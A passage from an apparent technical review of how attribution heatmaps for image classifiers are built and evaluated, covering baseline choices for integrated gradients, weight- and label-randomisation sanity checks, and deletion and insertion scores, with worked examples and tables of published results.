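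The scores also depend on the path. Starting from $(0, 0)$ but brightening pixel 1 fully before pixel 2 gives scores of 0 and 1, because pixel 1 changes while pixel 2 is still black. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line on grounds of symmetry, since two pixels with interchangeable roles and equal values should get equal scores. Others found counterexamples to their original claims that the method is unique, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives corrected versions. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) replaces the straight line with a path that changes the least important pixels first, which reduces noise outside the object. None of these arguments determines which baseline to use, because completeness holds for any baseline.

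### Pixels that match the baseline

A pixel that equals its baseline value has $x_i - x'_i = 0$ and scores zero, however much the network depends on it. The same blindness affects pixel replacement without gradients. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows a killer whale whose black parts are missing from the heatmap because the baseline is black. It compares several alternatives:

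| Baseline | Pixels that get too little credit | Other drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Dark ones | Unlike the training photographs |
| One image of random noise | Those that happen to match the noise | Adds its own pattern to the map |
| Blurred copy | Those that resemble their surroundings | Keeps colour and coarse shape |
| Farthest possible image | None score zero just for their colour | Is a crude negative of the photograph, so it isn't free of signal |

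Averaging the maps from many noise baselines keeps a pixel from scoring low just because it happens to match one baseline. In a linear network, however, averaging over uniform noise gives the same scores as a mid-grey baseline, so mid-grey pixels score zero regardless of their weights.

Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of such averaging on 1,000 ImageNet photographs in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*. They used noise to replace the parts of each photograph with the highest values on its map, then recorded the network's remaining output, so a lower score is better.

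| Baseline, on DenseNet121 | Output remaining | Roughness of the map |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 23.63 | 1.52 |
| One noise image | 21.51 | 1.62 |
| Average over five noise images | 21.54 | 1.52 |

Averaging five maps made the result smoother but no better at finding the regions that lower the output, so here the smoother map was not more faithful. Noise baselines beat black ones, but the test also replaced pixels with noise, which probably favours them. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* similarly found that the blurred baseline did particularly well when the test removed pixels by blurring.

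### Expected gradients

Expected gradients replaces invented baselines with real photographs. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, draw a random training image $x'$ and a random point $\alpha$ on the path for each sample, and average the results:

$$\text{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\; \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

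The scores add up to the image's output minus the average output over the training images. For $f = x_1 x_2$, averaging over the three baselines in the earlier table gives each pixel a score of 0.5. Adding a fourth baseline, $(1, 1)$, which is identical to the image under study, lowers each score to 0.375 because the average baseline output rises to 0.25.

Erion and colleagues tested the method on synthetic tables of numbers, not photographs. It beat integrated gradients on 17 of 18 measures, but usually by very little. On the first measure it scored 3.73 against 3.67, while the plain gradient scored 0.10. They report $p = 0.00007$, but this treats the 18 measures as independent tests, when in fact all of them score the same explanations in slightly different ways.

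Using real photographs as baselines has its own problems. A blend of two photographs, such as a whale and a kitchen, is still unlike any training image, and averaging over many baselines takes more samples to converge than using a single path. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) adds that the method often gives too much importance to irrelevant background. This may happen because the baselines' backgrounds also differ from the background of the photograph being explained.

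*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* points out that expected gradients is close to SmoothGrad multiplied by the image when the baselines are drawn from noise centred on the photograph. The two methods still measure different things. In a linear network, expected gradients with these baselines averages to zero for every pixel, because the brighter and darker baselines cancel out.

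### BlurIG

Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, change the path instead. Their method, BlurIG, starts from a completely blurred copy and gradually sharpens it:

$$\text{BlurIG}(u) = \int_{\alpha=\infty}^{0} \frac{\partial f(L_\alpha)}{\partial L_\alpha(u)}\,\frac{\partial L_\alpha(u)}{\partial \alpha}\,d\alpha$$

Here $L_\alpha$ is the image after a Gaussian blur of strength $\alpha$, and $u$ is a pixel. The argument for this path is that blurring never creates a new bright or dark spot or strengthens an existing one, so it can only destroy features. Fading from a noise image creates new spots, and Xu and colleagues show a starfish photograph for which the noise baseline produced marks away from the starfish.

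The path also shows the level of detail at which the output rises. Most of the credit accumulated as the blur width fell from 3 pixels to 0 for a Maltese dog, and from 6 to 3 for a steel arch bridge.

In a photograph that the network classified as "eggnog", BlurIG highlighted the carton's label, while two other methods highlighted the top of the container. Xu and colleagues then tested similar containers without the label, and the network classified them as "water jug". This test is better evidence than the map itself because its result could have contradicted the map.

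BlurIG still depends on a baseline, although Xu and colleagues say that it does away with the parameter. The fully blurred image plays that role, and the researcher chooses the maximum blur. The rate of change $\partial L_\alpha / \partial \alpha$ is near zero inside large, even areas and high around edges, so some of the map's crispness comes from the photograph rather than the network. In Myana and colleagues' comparison, BlurIG had a higher insertion score than ordinary integrated gradients on three networks and a lower one on the other three.

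### Healthy baselines for medical images

In some medical images, the sign of disease is something missing. In pressure recordings from the oesophagus, for example, it can be the absence of normal pressure waves, so the low values are the evidence. A path method with a black baseline assigns these values no attribution because they match the baseline.

*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter requirement called semantic missingness, under which the baseline should show the same patient without the disease. The model's output for the disease should be near zero on the baseline, which should also look like a plausible scan and stay close to the patient's own image.

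They generated such images in two ways. In the first, a variational autoencoder compressed the scan into a short code, adjusted the code until the classifier's output moved towards "healthy", and decoded it into an image. In the second, a diffusion model conditioned to produce healthy scans added noise to the scan and removed it again, without using the classifier. They compared the baselines on three datasets in which masks mark the diseased region. The table gives the share of each map's total that fell outside the mask, so lower is better.

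| Baseline | Oesophageal pressure | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 85% | 92% | 65% |
| White | 88% | 90% | 84% |
| Blurred copy | 89% | 87% | 81% |
| Random noise | 92% | 94% | 82% |
| 50 training images (expected gradients) | 83% | 92% | 75% |
| 50 healthy images from other patients | 82% | 92% | 74% |
| Healthy version, autoencoder | 72% | 88% | 61% |
| Healthy version, diffusion | 75% | 85% | 60% |

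A healthy version of the patient's own scan did better than healthy scans of other people, which supports the closeness requirement. The gains were modest on X-rays, where a simple blur came within two points of the best result. Even in the best maps, at least 60% of the total lay outside the marked region.

Overlap with a mask measures plausibility, and this baseline favours high overlap by construction. A perfect healthy version matches the scan everywhere outside the lesion, so every pixel there scores zero, however the network uses it. If a classifier relied partly on a hospital's label in the corner and the generator left the label alone, the heatmap would not show that reliance. Running the classifier on the healthy version is a useful check, since an output that stays high suggests the network relies on something the generator didn't change.

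The gradients add something beyond the generator's edits. When Geiger and colleagues used the plain difference between the scan and its healthy version as the map, 87% to 97% of it fell outside the mask.

Geiger and colleagues also tried to measure faithfulness by replacing the pixels ranked most important. As a check, they took the black-baseline map and erased everything outside the lesion mask, which should give a nearly ideal ranking if only the lesion matters. This map did not do well on any dataset. Either the classifiers used information outside the lesion or the replaced pixels themselves disturbed the output, and the experiment doesn't show which. They therefore don't rely on this test, so the study provides good evidence that healthy baselines give more plausible maps but little evidence that the maps are more faithful.

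### Entropy-regularised integrated gradients

Entropy-regularised integrated gradients, the method that Myana and colleagues propose, keeps the straight path but changes how the pixels share the credit. At each step $k$, the output changes by $\delta f^{(k)}$, and pixel $i$ gets a share that depends on its squared gradient $g_i^2$:

$$\text{score}_i = \sum_k w_i^{(k)}\,\delta f^{(k)}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{g_i^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_j^2/\tau}}$$

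A larger $\tau$ spreads the credit more evenly, which dampens spikes in the gradient. Myana and colleagues recommend $\tau = 3$. They tested stability by making 50 random changes to each of 100 photographs, altering each pixel value by at most 0.1, and recording the largest change in the map. The relative measure divides the change in the map by the map's overall size, and the change in the image by the image's overall size.

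| Method | ResNet101, absolute | ResNet101, relative | ViT-Base, absolute | ViT-Base, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.687 | 30.3 | 0.468 | 20.6 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.139 | 102.3 | 0.045 | 12.5 |
| BlurIG | 0.175 | 12.5 | 0.065 | 7.1 |
| Entropy-regularised | 0.00009 | 1.1 | 0.0003 | 4.9 |

On ResNet101, the new method is about 8,000 times as stable as integrated gradients by the absolute measure, but only 28 times as stable by the relative one. On ViT-Base, it is about four times as stable by the relative measure. The relative figures are more trustworthy because dividing every score in a map by 1,000 would improve the absolute measure 1,000-fold without making the map any more stable.

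Some of the remaining stability comes from crediting pixels with more than they contribute to the output. For example, the function $f = 2x_1$ doesn't depend on the second pixel. For the image $(1, 1)$ and a black baseline, integrated gradients gives scores of 2 and 0. With $\tau = 3$, the new weights are 0.79 and 0.21, so the scores are 1.58 and 0.42. A very large $\tau$ would give a perfectly stable map in which all pixels score the same.

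Myana and colleagues warn that stability doesn't guarantee faithfulness. Their method outperformed the strongest alternative by just 0.44% on average on tests that depend only on the ranking of pixels.

### The input-shift test

Stability tests change the image slightly and hope that the network's output stays about the same. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, devised a change that leaves the output exactly the same. They add a constant $m$ to every input and adjust the constants in the network's first layer to cancel it:

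$$w \cdot (x + m) + (b - w \cdot m) = w \cdot x + b$$

The two networks have the same weights and give the same output for every corresponding image, so a reliable heatmap should also be the same for both. For example, let $f = 2x_1 + x_2$ and $x = (1, 0.5)$, which gives an output of 2.5. Shifting the inputs by −1 gives $(0, -0.5)$, and the adjusted network, $2x_1 + x_2 + 3$, also outputs 2.5.

| Map | Original scores | Scores after the shift |
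|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Gradient times input | 2, 0.5 | 0, −0.5 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zero | 2, 0.5 | 0, −0.5 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of the darkest value | 2, 0.5 | 2, 0.5 |

Kindermans and colleagues found the same pattern with a network for handwritten digits, which they ran on pixel values from 0 to 1 and then from −1 to 0. SmoothGrad passed if the method it averaged did, and failed otherwise.

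A black baseline passes the constant-shift test only because the darkest value shifts with the data. Adding a checkerboard to the input instead of a single constant made integrated gradients fail with every baseline tested, and the checkerboard appeared in the heatmap.

The failures come from the baseline, not from integrating gradients. If the researcher shifts the baseline by the same $m$ as the image, the difference $x - x'$ doesn't change and neither does the map. In everyday use, a baseline of zero, like a fill of zero, can mean black or grey depending on the preprocessing. The safe procedure is to define the baseline as an ordinary image and preprocess it the same way as the photograph.

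Passing the test is weak evidence that a heatmap can be trusted. An edge detector's output doesn't depend on the network at all, yet it also passes when the shift is a single constant, because the edges stay where they were. Detecting this failure requires changing what the network has learned, for example by scrambling its weights.

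## Randomisation tests for heatmaps

A randomisation test scrambles what a network has learned and checks whether its heatmaps change. An edge detector fails the test because its output doesn't depend on the network. Adebayo and colleagues designed the tests to find published heatmap methods with the same fault. If a method gives nearly the same map for a trained network and a random one, the map can't help debug the trained network.

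### Scrambling the weights or the labels

The main test is called cascading randomisation:

1. Make a heatmap of a photograph with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers. Make the heatmap again for the same photograph and class.
3. Scramble the next layer down as well, and continue until every layer is random.
4. Compare each new map with the original.

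For Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, this took 17 steps. A variant scrambles one layer at a time and leaves the others trained, which shows whether the map depends on that layer.

For the label test, the researcher trains a second network of the same design on shuffled labels, so that a handwritten 3 may be labelled 7, until it gets more than 95% of the training images right. The network can do this only by memorising, so on new images it does no better than guessing. If a heatmap shows how images relate to their labels, it should look different for this network than for one trained on the true labels. Adebayo and colleagues ran this test on small networks for digits and clothing.

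Adebayo and colleagues compared maps in three ways. Rank correlation compares the order of the pixel values, with or without their signs. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows. The third measure, HOG, correlates histograms of the edge directions in small cells. Identical maps score 1 on each measure. When they compared gradient maps with random noise, the average scores were within 0.002 of zero.

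| Method | Weights scrambled | Labels shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes | Changes |
| Grad-CAM (adds up a late layer's channels, weighted by their average gradients) | Changes | Changes |
| Guided backpropagation (a gradient that drops negative values on the way back) | Hardly changes | Changes somewhat, but still marks most of the digit |
| Guided Grad-CAM (the product of the previous two) | Hardly changes | – |
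| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | Signs change, outlines stay | Signs change, outlines stay |

Gradients and Grad-CAM pass the randomisation tests, while guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM fail. In one example, guided backpropagation was applied to a network that estimated children's ages from X-rays of their bones, and the map was almost indistinguishable from the one it produced for a network with random weights. A doctor who saw only the trained network's map might well have found it convincing.

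How integrated gradients does on the randomisation test depends on whether the comparison keeps the signs. Take five pixels with brightness 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Suppose gradient times input gives 0, −0.25, 0.5, −0.75 and 1 before the network's weights are scrambled, and 0, 0.25, −0.5, 0.75 and 1 afterwards. The rank correlation is 0 with signs and 1 without them, because the absolute values in both maps equal the pixel brightnesses. In Adebayo and colleagues' maps of a bird, the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they scrambled the top layers, but the bird stayed visible.

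Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, agree with an earlier objection that integrated gradients passes the randomisation test if the comparison keeps the signs. That is a fair defence of the signed values, but it doesn't help a reader whose heatmap shows only absolute values, so the test should be run on the map that the reader will see.

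### Why an untrained network can draw outlines

The edge detector is a useful comparison because a random network can behave like one. Suppose a row of pixels is dark (0.2) on the left and bright (1) on the right. A filter slides along the row and multiplies each pixel's left neighbour by 1, the pixel itself by 0.5 and its right neighbour by −1. The network sets negative responses to zero and adds up the rest.

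In both flat areas every response is positive, so each pixel's derivative is 1 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.5. At the boundary two responses are negative and contribute nothing, so the derivatives of the four pixels around it become −0.5, −1, 1 and 1.5. The map is therefore uniform except at the edge, even though the filter is untrained.

Adebayo and colleagues derived this behaviour for a single layer with a 3 by 3 filter, and suggested that something similar may happen in deeper networks. They also multiplied a photograph by the output of an edge detector, and the result looked much like a guided backpropagation map. Outlines in a heatmap are therefore weak evidence that the network has learned anything about the object.

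### Failing because of the task

A method can also fail the test because the trained and random networks should have similar maps. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a correct map for the trained network marks the digit, and a random network may respond to it too. They suspect that many ImageNet photographs cause the same problem because they show one centred object.

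They built tasks in which the correct map should differ from a random network's:

- **Half digits.** The network decides whether the bottom half of a digit is missing.
- **Digits with shapes.** One network names the digit, and another says whether the image also contains a rectangle, a circle or neither.
- **Pairs of photographs.** Each image shows two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, but only the espresso's group of classes counts for the label.

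On all three, guided backpropagation gave visibly different maps for trained and random networks. For the espresso and baboon, the trained network's map marked only the espresso, while the random network's map marked both. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that these tests give no reason to prefer plain gradients to guided backpropagation, and that the tests may be too easy for a pass to mean much.

Yona and Greenfeld's examples refute the general claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the network, but they don't make the method safe for the X-ray, where a random network produced the same picture. Someone who uses a method on photographs of single objects needs to know whether it detects a change in the network on those photographs. Yona and Greenfeld also judge the maps by eye, on tasks chosen to make the difference large. The practical lesson is to run the test on the images and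 network in question, and to include some images with two objects if the maps look alike.

### Noise gets the best score

Binder and colleagues found that the randomisation test disagreed with another way of judging heatmaps. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each of 1,000 photographs with blurred patches and measured how far the network's output fell. By this measure, guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did much better than gradients and integrated gradients, which reversed their ranking in the randomisation test.

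One cause is the similarity measure. In each small window, SSIM multiplies a factor that compares the average values of maps $A$ and $B$ by a factor that compares their patterns. The pattern factor is

$$\frac{2\,\text{cov}(A,B) + c}{\text{var}(A) + \text{var}(B) + c}$$

where cov is the covariance of the two maps, var is the variance of each, and $c$ is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.4, this factor is about 0.4. If one map is unrelated noise, the covariance is 0 and so is the factor, apart from the small constant. The noise map gets the better score for "sensitivity", even though it contains no information about either network. Plain gradients are speckled, so some of their success on the test may come from the speckle.

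The other cause is that scrambling from the top leaves much of the computation in place. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no higher layer can, so a faithful map leaves the lake blank both before and after scrambling. Strong activations also tend to stay important. If a neuron receives inputs of 10 and 2 and multiplies each by a random weight from the same bell curve centred on zero, the smaller input makes the larger contribution only about 13% of the time.

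Skip connections preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues scrambled a single late layer of ResNet-34, the class scores still correlated with the original ones because the skip connection carried most of the signal around that layer. The network had changed only a little, so a heatmap that changed completely would have misrepresented it.

These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change, but they are a weaker defence of guided backpropagation. The argument about intact lower layers doesn't apply once all the weights are random, as they were in the X-ray example. The blur test may also favour maps of outlines, since blurring mainly removes edges and texture, so an edge detector would be a useful control there too. Binder and colleagues accept that a map should change when the weights do, and recommend using the randomisation test only as pass or fail.

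### Repairing the test

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two modified versions of the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). One of them, Smooth MPRT, averages the maps from several perturbed copies of the image before the comparison. Averaging removes some of the speckle, so noise does less to raise a method's score.

Efficient MPRT scrambles the whole network once and checks whether the map's entropy, a measure of how varied its values are, goes up, instead of comparing the two maps pixel by pixel. To calculate entropy, the test sorts the pixels into bins by value. If 90% fall in one bin and 10% in another, the entropy is 0.33, and if scrambling spreads them evenly over four bins, it rises to 1.39. A method that always produces noise gives maps with high entropy before and after scrambling, so it no longer passes.

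Hedström and colleagues report that both versions are more reliable than the original. However, the entropy version depends on a random network giving a more complicated map than a trained one. If scrambling the network makes the map completely flat, as can happen with perturbation heatmaps, entropy computed from bins falls to zero even though the map has changed.

### Results from 2026, including transformers

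*Playing the network backward* (2026) gives the widest recent comparison. It measures how similar each method's maps remain to the originals after scrambling all the convolutional and linear layers, and averages the results over 565 photographs. The table shows rank correlation without signs, followed by HOG similarity. Values near zero mean little of the original map remains.

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 (transformer) |
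|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.15 / 0.13 | 0.00 / 0.04 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.08 / 0.10 | 0.23 / 0.21 | 0.01 / 0.04 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.01 / 0.07 | 0.02 / 0.07 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 0.21 / 0.35 | 0.28 / 0.42 | 0.27 / 0.36 |
| LIME | 0.26 / 0.86 | Flat map | 0.25 / 0.86 |
| SHAP | 0.08 / 0.87 | Flat map | 0.13 / 0.87 |

Judged by HOG scores alone, LIME and SHAP would seem to fail clearly on VGG-16 and the transformer, again because the superpixels give the maps the same borders before and after scrambling. The order of the regions changes far more. On ResNet-50, the maps went flat because the scrambled network's output no longer depended on which superpixels were visible.

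The scrambling also left trained values in the normalisation layers of ResNet-50 and the transformer, and in the part of the transformer's attention layers that determines which tokens are combined. These values may account for some of the remaining similarity.

The result of a randomisation test also depends on which photographs are used. *Playing the network backward* scrambled only part of each network and checked whether the photographs whose gradient maps changed least were also those whose relevance-propagation maps changed least. The rank correlation was between −0.10 and 0.30 across the three networks, so a handful of photographs is a poor basis for judging the methods.

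Cosine similarity, another common measure, can completely hide a change when all the values in a map are positive. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of a vision transformer for medical images, one method's maps from before and after full scrambling had a cosine similarity of 0.963, but the overlap between their top tenths was 0.109, where chance would give 0.10. RISE maps also kept a cosine similarity close to 1 while their ranking deteriorated.

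RISE is especially prone to this because it gives irrelevant regions a large positive value. In the goldfish example, fish scored 0.85 and water 0.625. A map with values 0.85, 0.85, 0.625 and 0.625 disagrees about every region with a map that has the same values in reverse order, yet their cosine similarity is 0.95. Subtracting each map's mean first lowers the similarity to −1.

Other recent work uses the test more loosely. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) runs the cascade on a transformer and relies on visual inspection to conclude that the maps change. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) scrambles ten randomly chosen layers and measures the distance between the maps. Ten layers are a larger share of a small network than of a large one, so the results are harder to compare across network sizes. The benchmark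 by Nishankar and colleagues evaluates heatmaps on five criteria, none of which is a randomisation test.

### Why perturbation heatmaps pass so easily

A sliding-window heatmap comes directly from the network's outputs, so scrambling the weights changes the map if it changes how the output responds to covering a region. Any outlines in the map also depend on those outputs, except for borders that come from the covered regions themselves.

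This holds even when the baseline is a poor choice. In the three-pixel model from the section on fills, with score $f = 2x_1 - x_2 + 3x_3$, image (0, 0.8, 1) and a white baseline, the drops are −2, 0.2 and 0. Changing the weights to −1, 3 and 0.5 makes the drops 1, −0.6 and 0. The map has changed, so the method passes. But the third pixel, which had the largest weight in the original model, scores zero both times because it is already white.

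Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, tested five perturbation methods on networks that play video games, using 1,000 screens from each of four games. They scrambled the networks' weights, starting at the output layer. The maps from sliding squares, RISE and SARFA, a method that isolates effects on the chosen action, clearly depended on the weights. LIME's maps did too, except when compared using HOG, for the reason given earlier.

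Only Noise Sensitivity depended much less on the output layer. This method blurs a small circle of the screen and adds up the squared changes in the outputs for all the actions:

$$S = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \big(q_a(x) - q_a(x')\big)^2$$

where $q_a$ is the network's estimate of how good action $a$ is. An invented example shows what goes wrong. Suppose the last hidden layer has two neurons, and the outputs for "jump" and "stay" each copy one of them. Blurring region A lowers the "stay" neuron by 2, and blurring region B lowers the "jump" neuron by 1. Now swap the output weights, so that each action copies the other neuron.

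| Region | All actions, before | All actions, after | "Jump" only, before | "Jump" only, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The swap completely changes what makes the network jump, but the map that sums over actions stays the same. Huber and colleagues tried replacing the blur with black circles, which made almost no difference. They also tried scoring only the chosen action, which made the map much more dependent on the weights. The problem was therefore the choice of output, not the fill.

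They also show that passing the randomisation test is little evidence that the fill was well chosen. The sliding-square method passed cleanly, but its scores on a separate test depended heavily on the fill. In that test, they restored hidden pixels in order of importance and measured how quickly the network's estimate recovered, with higher scores for faster recovery. For Pac-Man, maps made with a black square scored 3.08 when the hidden pixels were black, compared with 0.53 for random maps. When the hidden pixels were random noise, black-square maps scored 0.54, random maps 0.85 and grey-square maps 2.98.

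### One method, different networks

A heatmap method that passes a randomisation test on one network may fail it on another. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) tested guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, with and without SmoothGrad's averaging, on three networks that find and label objects. It didn't test perturbation heatmaps, so its results are only indirect evidence about them.

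They scored the changes by eye on 15 images, with higher scores for greater sensitivity to the weights. All four methods scored 7 on the detector EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, integrated gradients scored 5 and guided backpropagation only 1. The guided backpropagation maps had a checkerboard pattern that persisted after scrambling, and SSIM stayed high because the checkerboards before and after were similar.

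Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the result depends more on the detector than on the method. This is partly because guided backpropagation differs from a plain gradient only where a layer sets negative values to zero. EfficientDet-D0 has no such layers, so the method that succeeded there was a plain gradient.

The study also reports its test results inconsistently. According to its results section, every method passes the weight test. According to its conclusion, only EfficientDet-D0 passes both the weight and label tests, even though the label test used only a version of SSD. The study's observation about architectures is more useful than its ranking of detectors.

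### Rescaling can turn noise into structure

Most software stretches a heatmap's values to fill the colour range, which can make a randomisation test misleading. Suppose covering a dog's face lowers a trained network's output by 0.6, while covering any part of the image lowers the scrambled network's output by at most 0.00002. The scrambled network's map would be blank if both maps shared a colour scale, but when each is stretched separately, both have bright red spots. The spots in the scrambled network's map may only reflect rounding error or the outline of the covered patch.

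In their label test, Padmanabhan and colleagues compared a detector trained on correct labels with one trained on random labels, and rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1. For one object, the peaks before rescaling were about 0.0006 in one map and 10⁻¹⁷ in the other, a difference of more than ten trillion times. After rescaling, the two networks appear to have comparable amounts of evidence.

Rank correlation doesn't solve this, because it also ignores the size of the values. Drops of 0.00001, 0.00003 and 0.00002 have the same order as drops of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. Before computing similarity, the researcher should plot both maps on the trained network's scale and print their largest raw values. If the scrambled network's map is flat on this scale, it has changed, even if stretching its values brings out a similar pattern.

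RISE and LIME should also use exactly the same masks for the trained and scrambled networks. Otherwise an unstable method can pass the test only because the random masks differ. The repeat-run check described earlier shows how much different masks change the heatmap for the trained network.

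## Scoring heatmaps by deleting and inserting pixels

A heatmap can pass a randomisation test and still rank the regions of a photograph in the wrong order. Deletion and insertion scores test this ranking. For deletion, the researcher removes pixels from the photograph, starting with those the heatmap ranks highest, and records how the network's output changes. For insertion, the researcher records the change while restoring the pixels to an emptied copy in the same order. Something has to replace the removed pixels, so the scores depend on a baseline, as the heatmaps do.

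### The two procedures

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the scores under these names in their paper on RISE. Deletion works as follows:

1. Rank the pixels by their heatmap values, highest first.
2. Run the network on the photograph and record its output for the class.
3. Set the next $N$ pixels in the ranking to the baseline and run the network again.
4. Repeat step 3 until no original pixels remain.
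5. Plot the output against the fraction of pixels removed. The area under this curve is the deletion score.

A low score is good, because the output should collapse early if the highest-ranked pixels matter most. Insertion starts from an image made only of the baseline and restores the original pixels in order of rank, so a high score is good. If $m_k$ is the mask that keeps only the $k$ highest-ranked of $d$ pixels, the two scores are approximately

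$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{deletion:}\quad & \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} f\big((1-m_k)\cdot x + m_k\cdot b\big) \\
\text{insertion:}\quad & \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} f\big(m_k\cdot x + (1-m_k)\cdot b\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) described an earlier version of this test, which they called pixel flipping, in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They used handwritten digits with pixel values from −1 (white) to 1 (black), and flipped a pixel by multiplying its value by −1. Flipping the highest-scoring pixels of a 3 turned it into an 8. This fits the heatmap, which had marked the gaps on the left of the 3 as evidence for a 3. They also warned that pixels in photographs have no such obvious opposite, since a grey box may hide a flower but not a grey road.

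In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) extended the procedure to photographs. They replaced squares of 9 by 9 pixels with uniform random noise and stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image. They chose noise because they wanted a region to count as relevant only if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowers the output. But noise is only one kind of replacement, and it adds the same kind of speckle every time.

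Samek and colleagues call their procedure "most relevant first" and report the area over the curve, so a higher value is better. The opposite, "least relevant first", removes the lowest-ranked pixels first. With the same baseline, it produces the same images as insertion, in reverse order, so the area under the curve is the same.

Petsiuk and colleagues used different baselines for their two scores. For insertion they started from a blurred copy, because restoring a region to a plain canvas can create a misleading shape, such as an oval that may look like a balloon. For deletion they used a constant value, because a good classifier can often infer the content of a small blurred region from its surroundings. Both reasons are sensible. Petsiuk and colleagues also mention that the blurred canvas gave every method a higher insertion score, but this is no reason to think it measures faithfulness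 better. Brunke and colleagues add that a blur width of 5 pixels, which they attribute to Petsiuk and colleagues, can leave the class output well above zero, so that insertion starts from an image the network still partly recognises.

The researcher also has to choose which output to record. Petsiuk and colleagues record the probability of the class, which can change because of evidence for other classes. Recording accuracy is even riskier. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, show that accuracy can favour the wrong order even in a linear model. Suppose pixel A adds 3 to the scores of both "husky" and "wolf", pixel B adds 2 to "husky" only, and "wolf" gets a constant 0.5. The network predicts "husky", by 5 to 3.5. Removing A lowers the "husky" score most but leaves the label unchanged, at 2 to 0.5. Removing B changes the label to "wolf",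 at 3.5 to 3. A correct heatmap for the "husky" score ranks A first, but an accuracy test would rate it below a heatmap that ranks B first.

Averaging the scores over many photographs is also a problem because, as Brunke and colleagues point out, the scores are not normalised. The output for a photograph that starts at 0.4 has less room to fall than the output for one that starts at 0.9. Dividing each curve by its starting value would give both photographs equal weight.

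### Two pixels are enough to reverse the result

If a network outputs $f = 3x_1 + x_2$, an image with $x_1 = 0.1$ and $x_2 = 0.9$ gives $f = 1.2$. A heatmap can rank the two pixels in only two ways. The table shows the output with zero, one and two pixels removed, with the deletion score in brackets.

| What "removing" a pixel does | Pixel 1 first | Pixel 2 first |
|---|---|---|
| Sets it to 0 | 1.2, 0.9, 0 (0.75) | 1.2, 0.3, 0 (0.45) |
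| Lowers it by 0.5 | 1.2, −0.3, −0.8 (−0.05) | 1.2, 0.7, −0.8 (0.45) |

With a baseline of zero, the better heatmap ranks pixel 2 first. If removal instead lowers a pixel by 0.5, the better heatmap ranks pixel 1 first. The network and the image are the same in both rows.

A gradient map gives the pixels values of 3 and 1, so it wins in the second row and loses in the first. Gradient times input gives 0.3 and 0.9, so it does the opposite. Insertion gives the same result as deletion here. Starting from zero, restoring pixel 2 first gives outputs of 0, 0.9 and 1.2, which is better than the 0, 0.3 and 1.2 from restoring pixel 1 first.

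The same reasoning works for any number of pixels. In a linear model, removing pixel $i$ lowers the output by a fixed amount $\Delta_i$, whatever else is missing. If we number the pixels in the order of their removal, the outputs after each step add up to

$$\sum_{k=1}^{d} f(x^{(k)}) = d\,f(x) - \sum_{i=1}^{d} (d-i+1)\,\Delta_i$$

The first pixel's drop counts $d$ times, because it lowers the output at every step, and the last pixel's drop counts once. The sum is therefore smallest when the largest drops come first, so the best-scoring heatmap ranks pixels by how much the output falls when each is replaced with the score's own baseline.

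### What the linear-model propositions establish

Picard and colleagues state two propositions about linear models. The first is that gradient times input, integrated gradients, single-pixel occlusion and RISE all achieve the best deletion score when removal sets pixels to zero. This is correct if the heatmap methods also use zero as their baseline, because all four then rank pixels by $w_i x_i$, the pixel's weight times its value, which equals the drop $\Delta_i$. The same methods are optimal for insertion.

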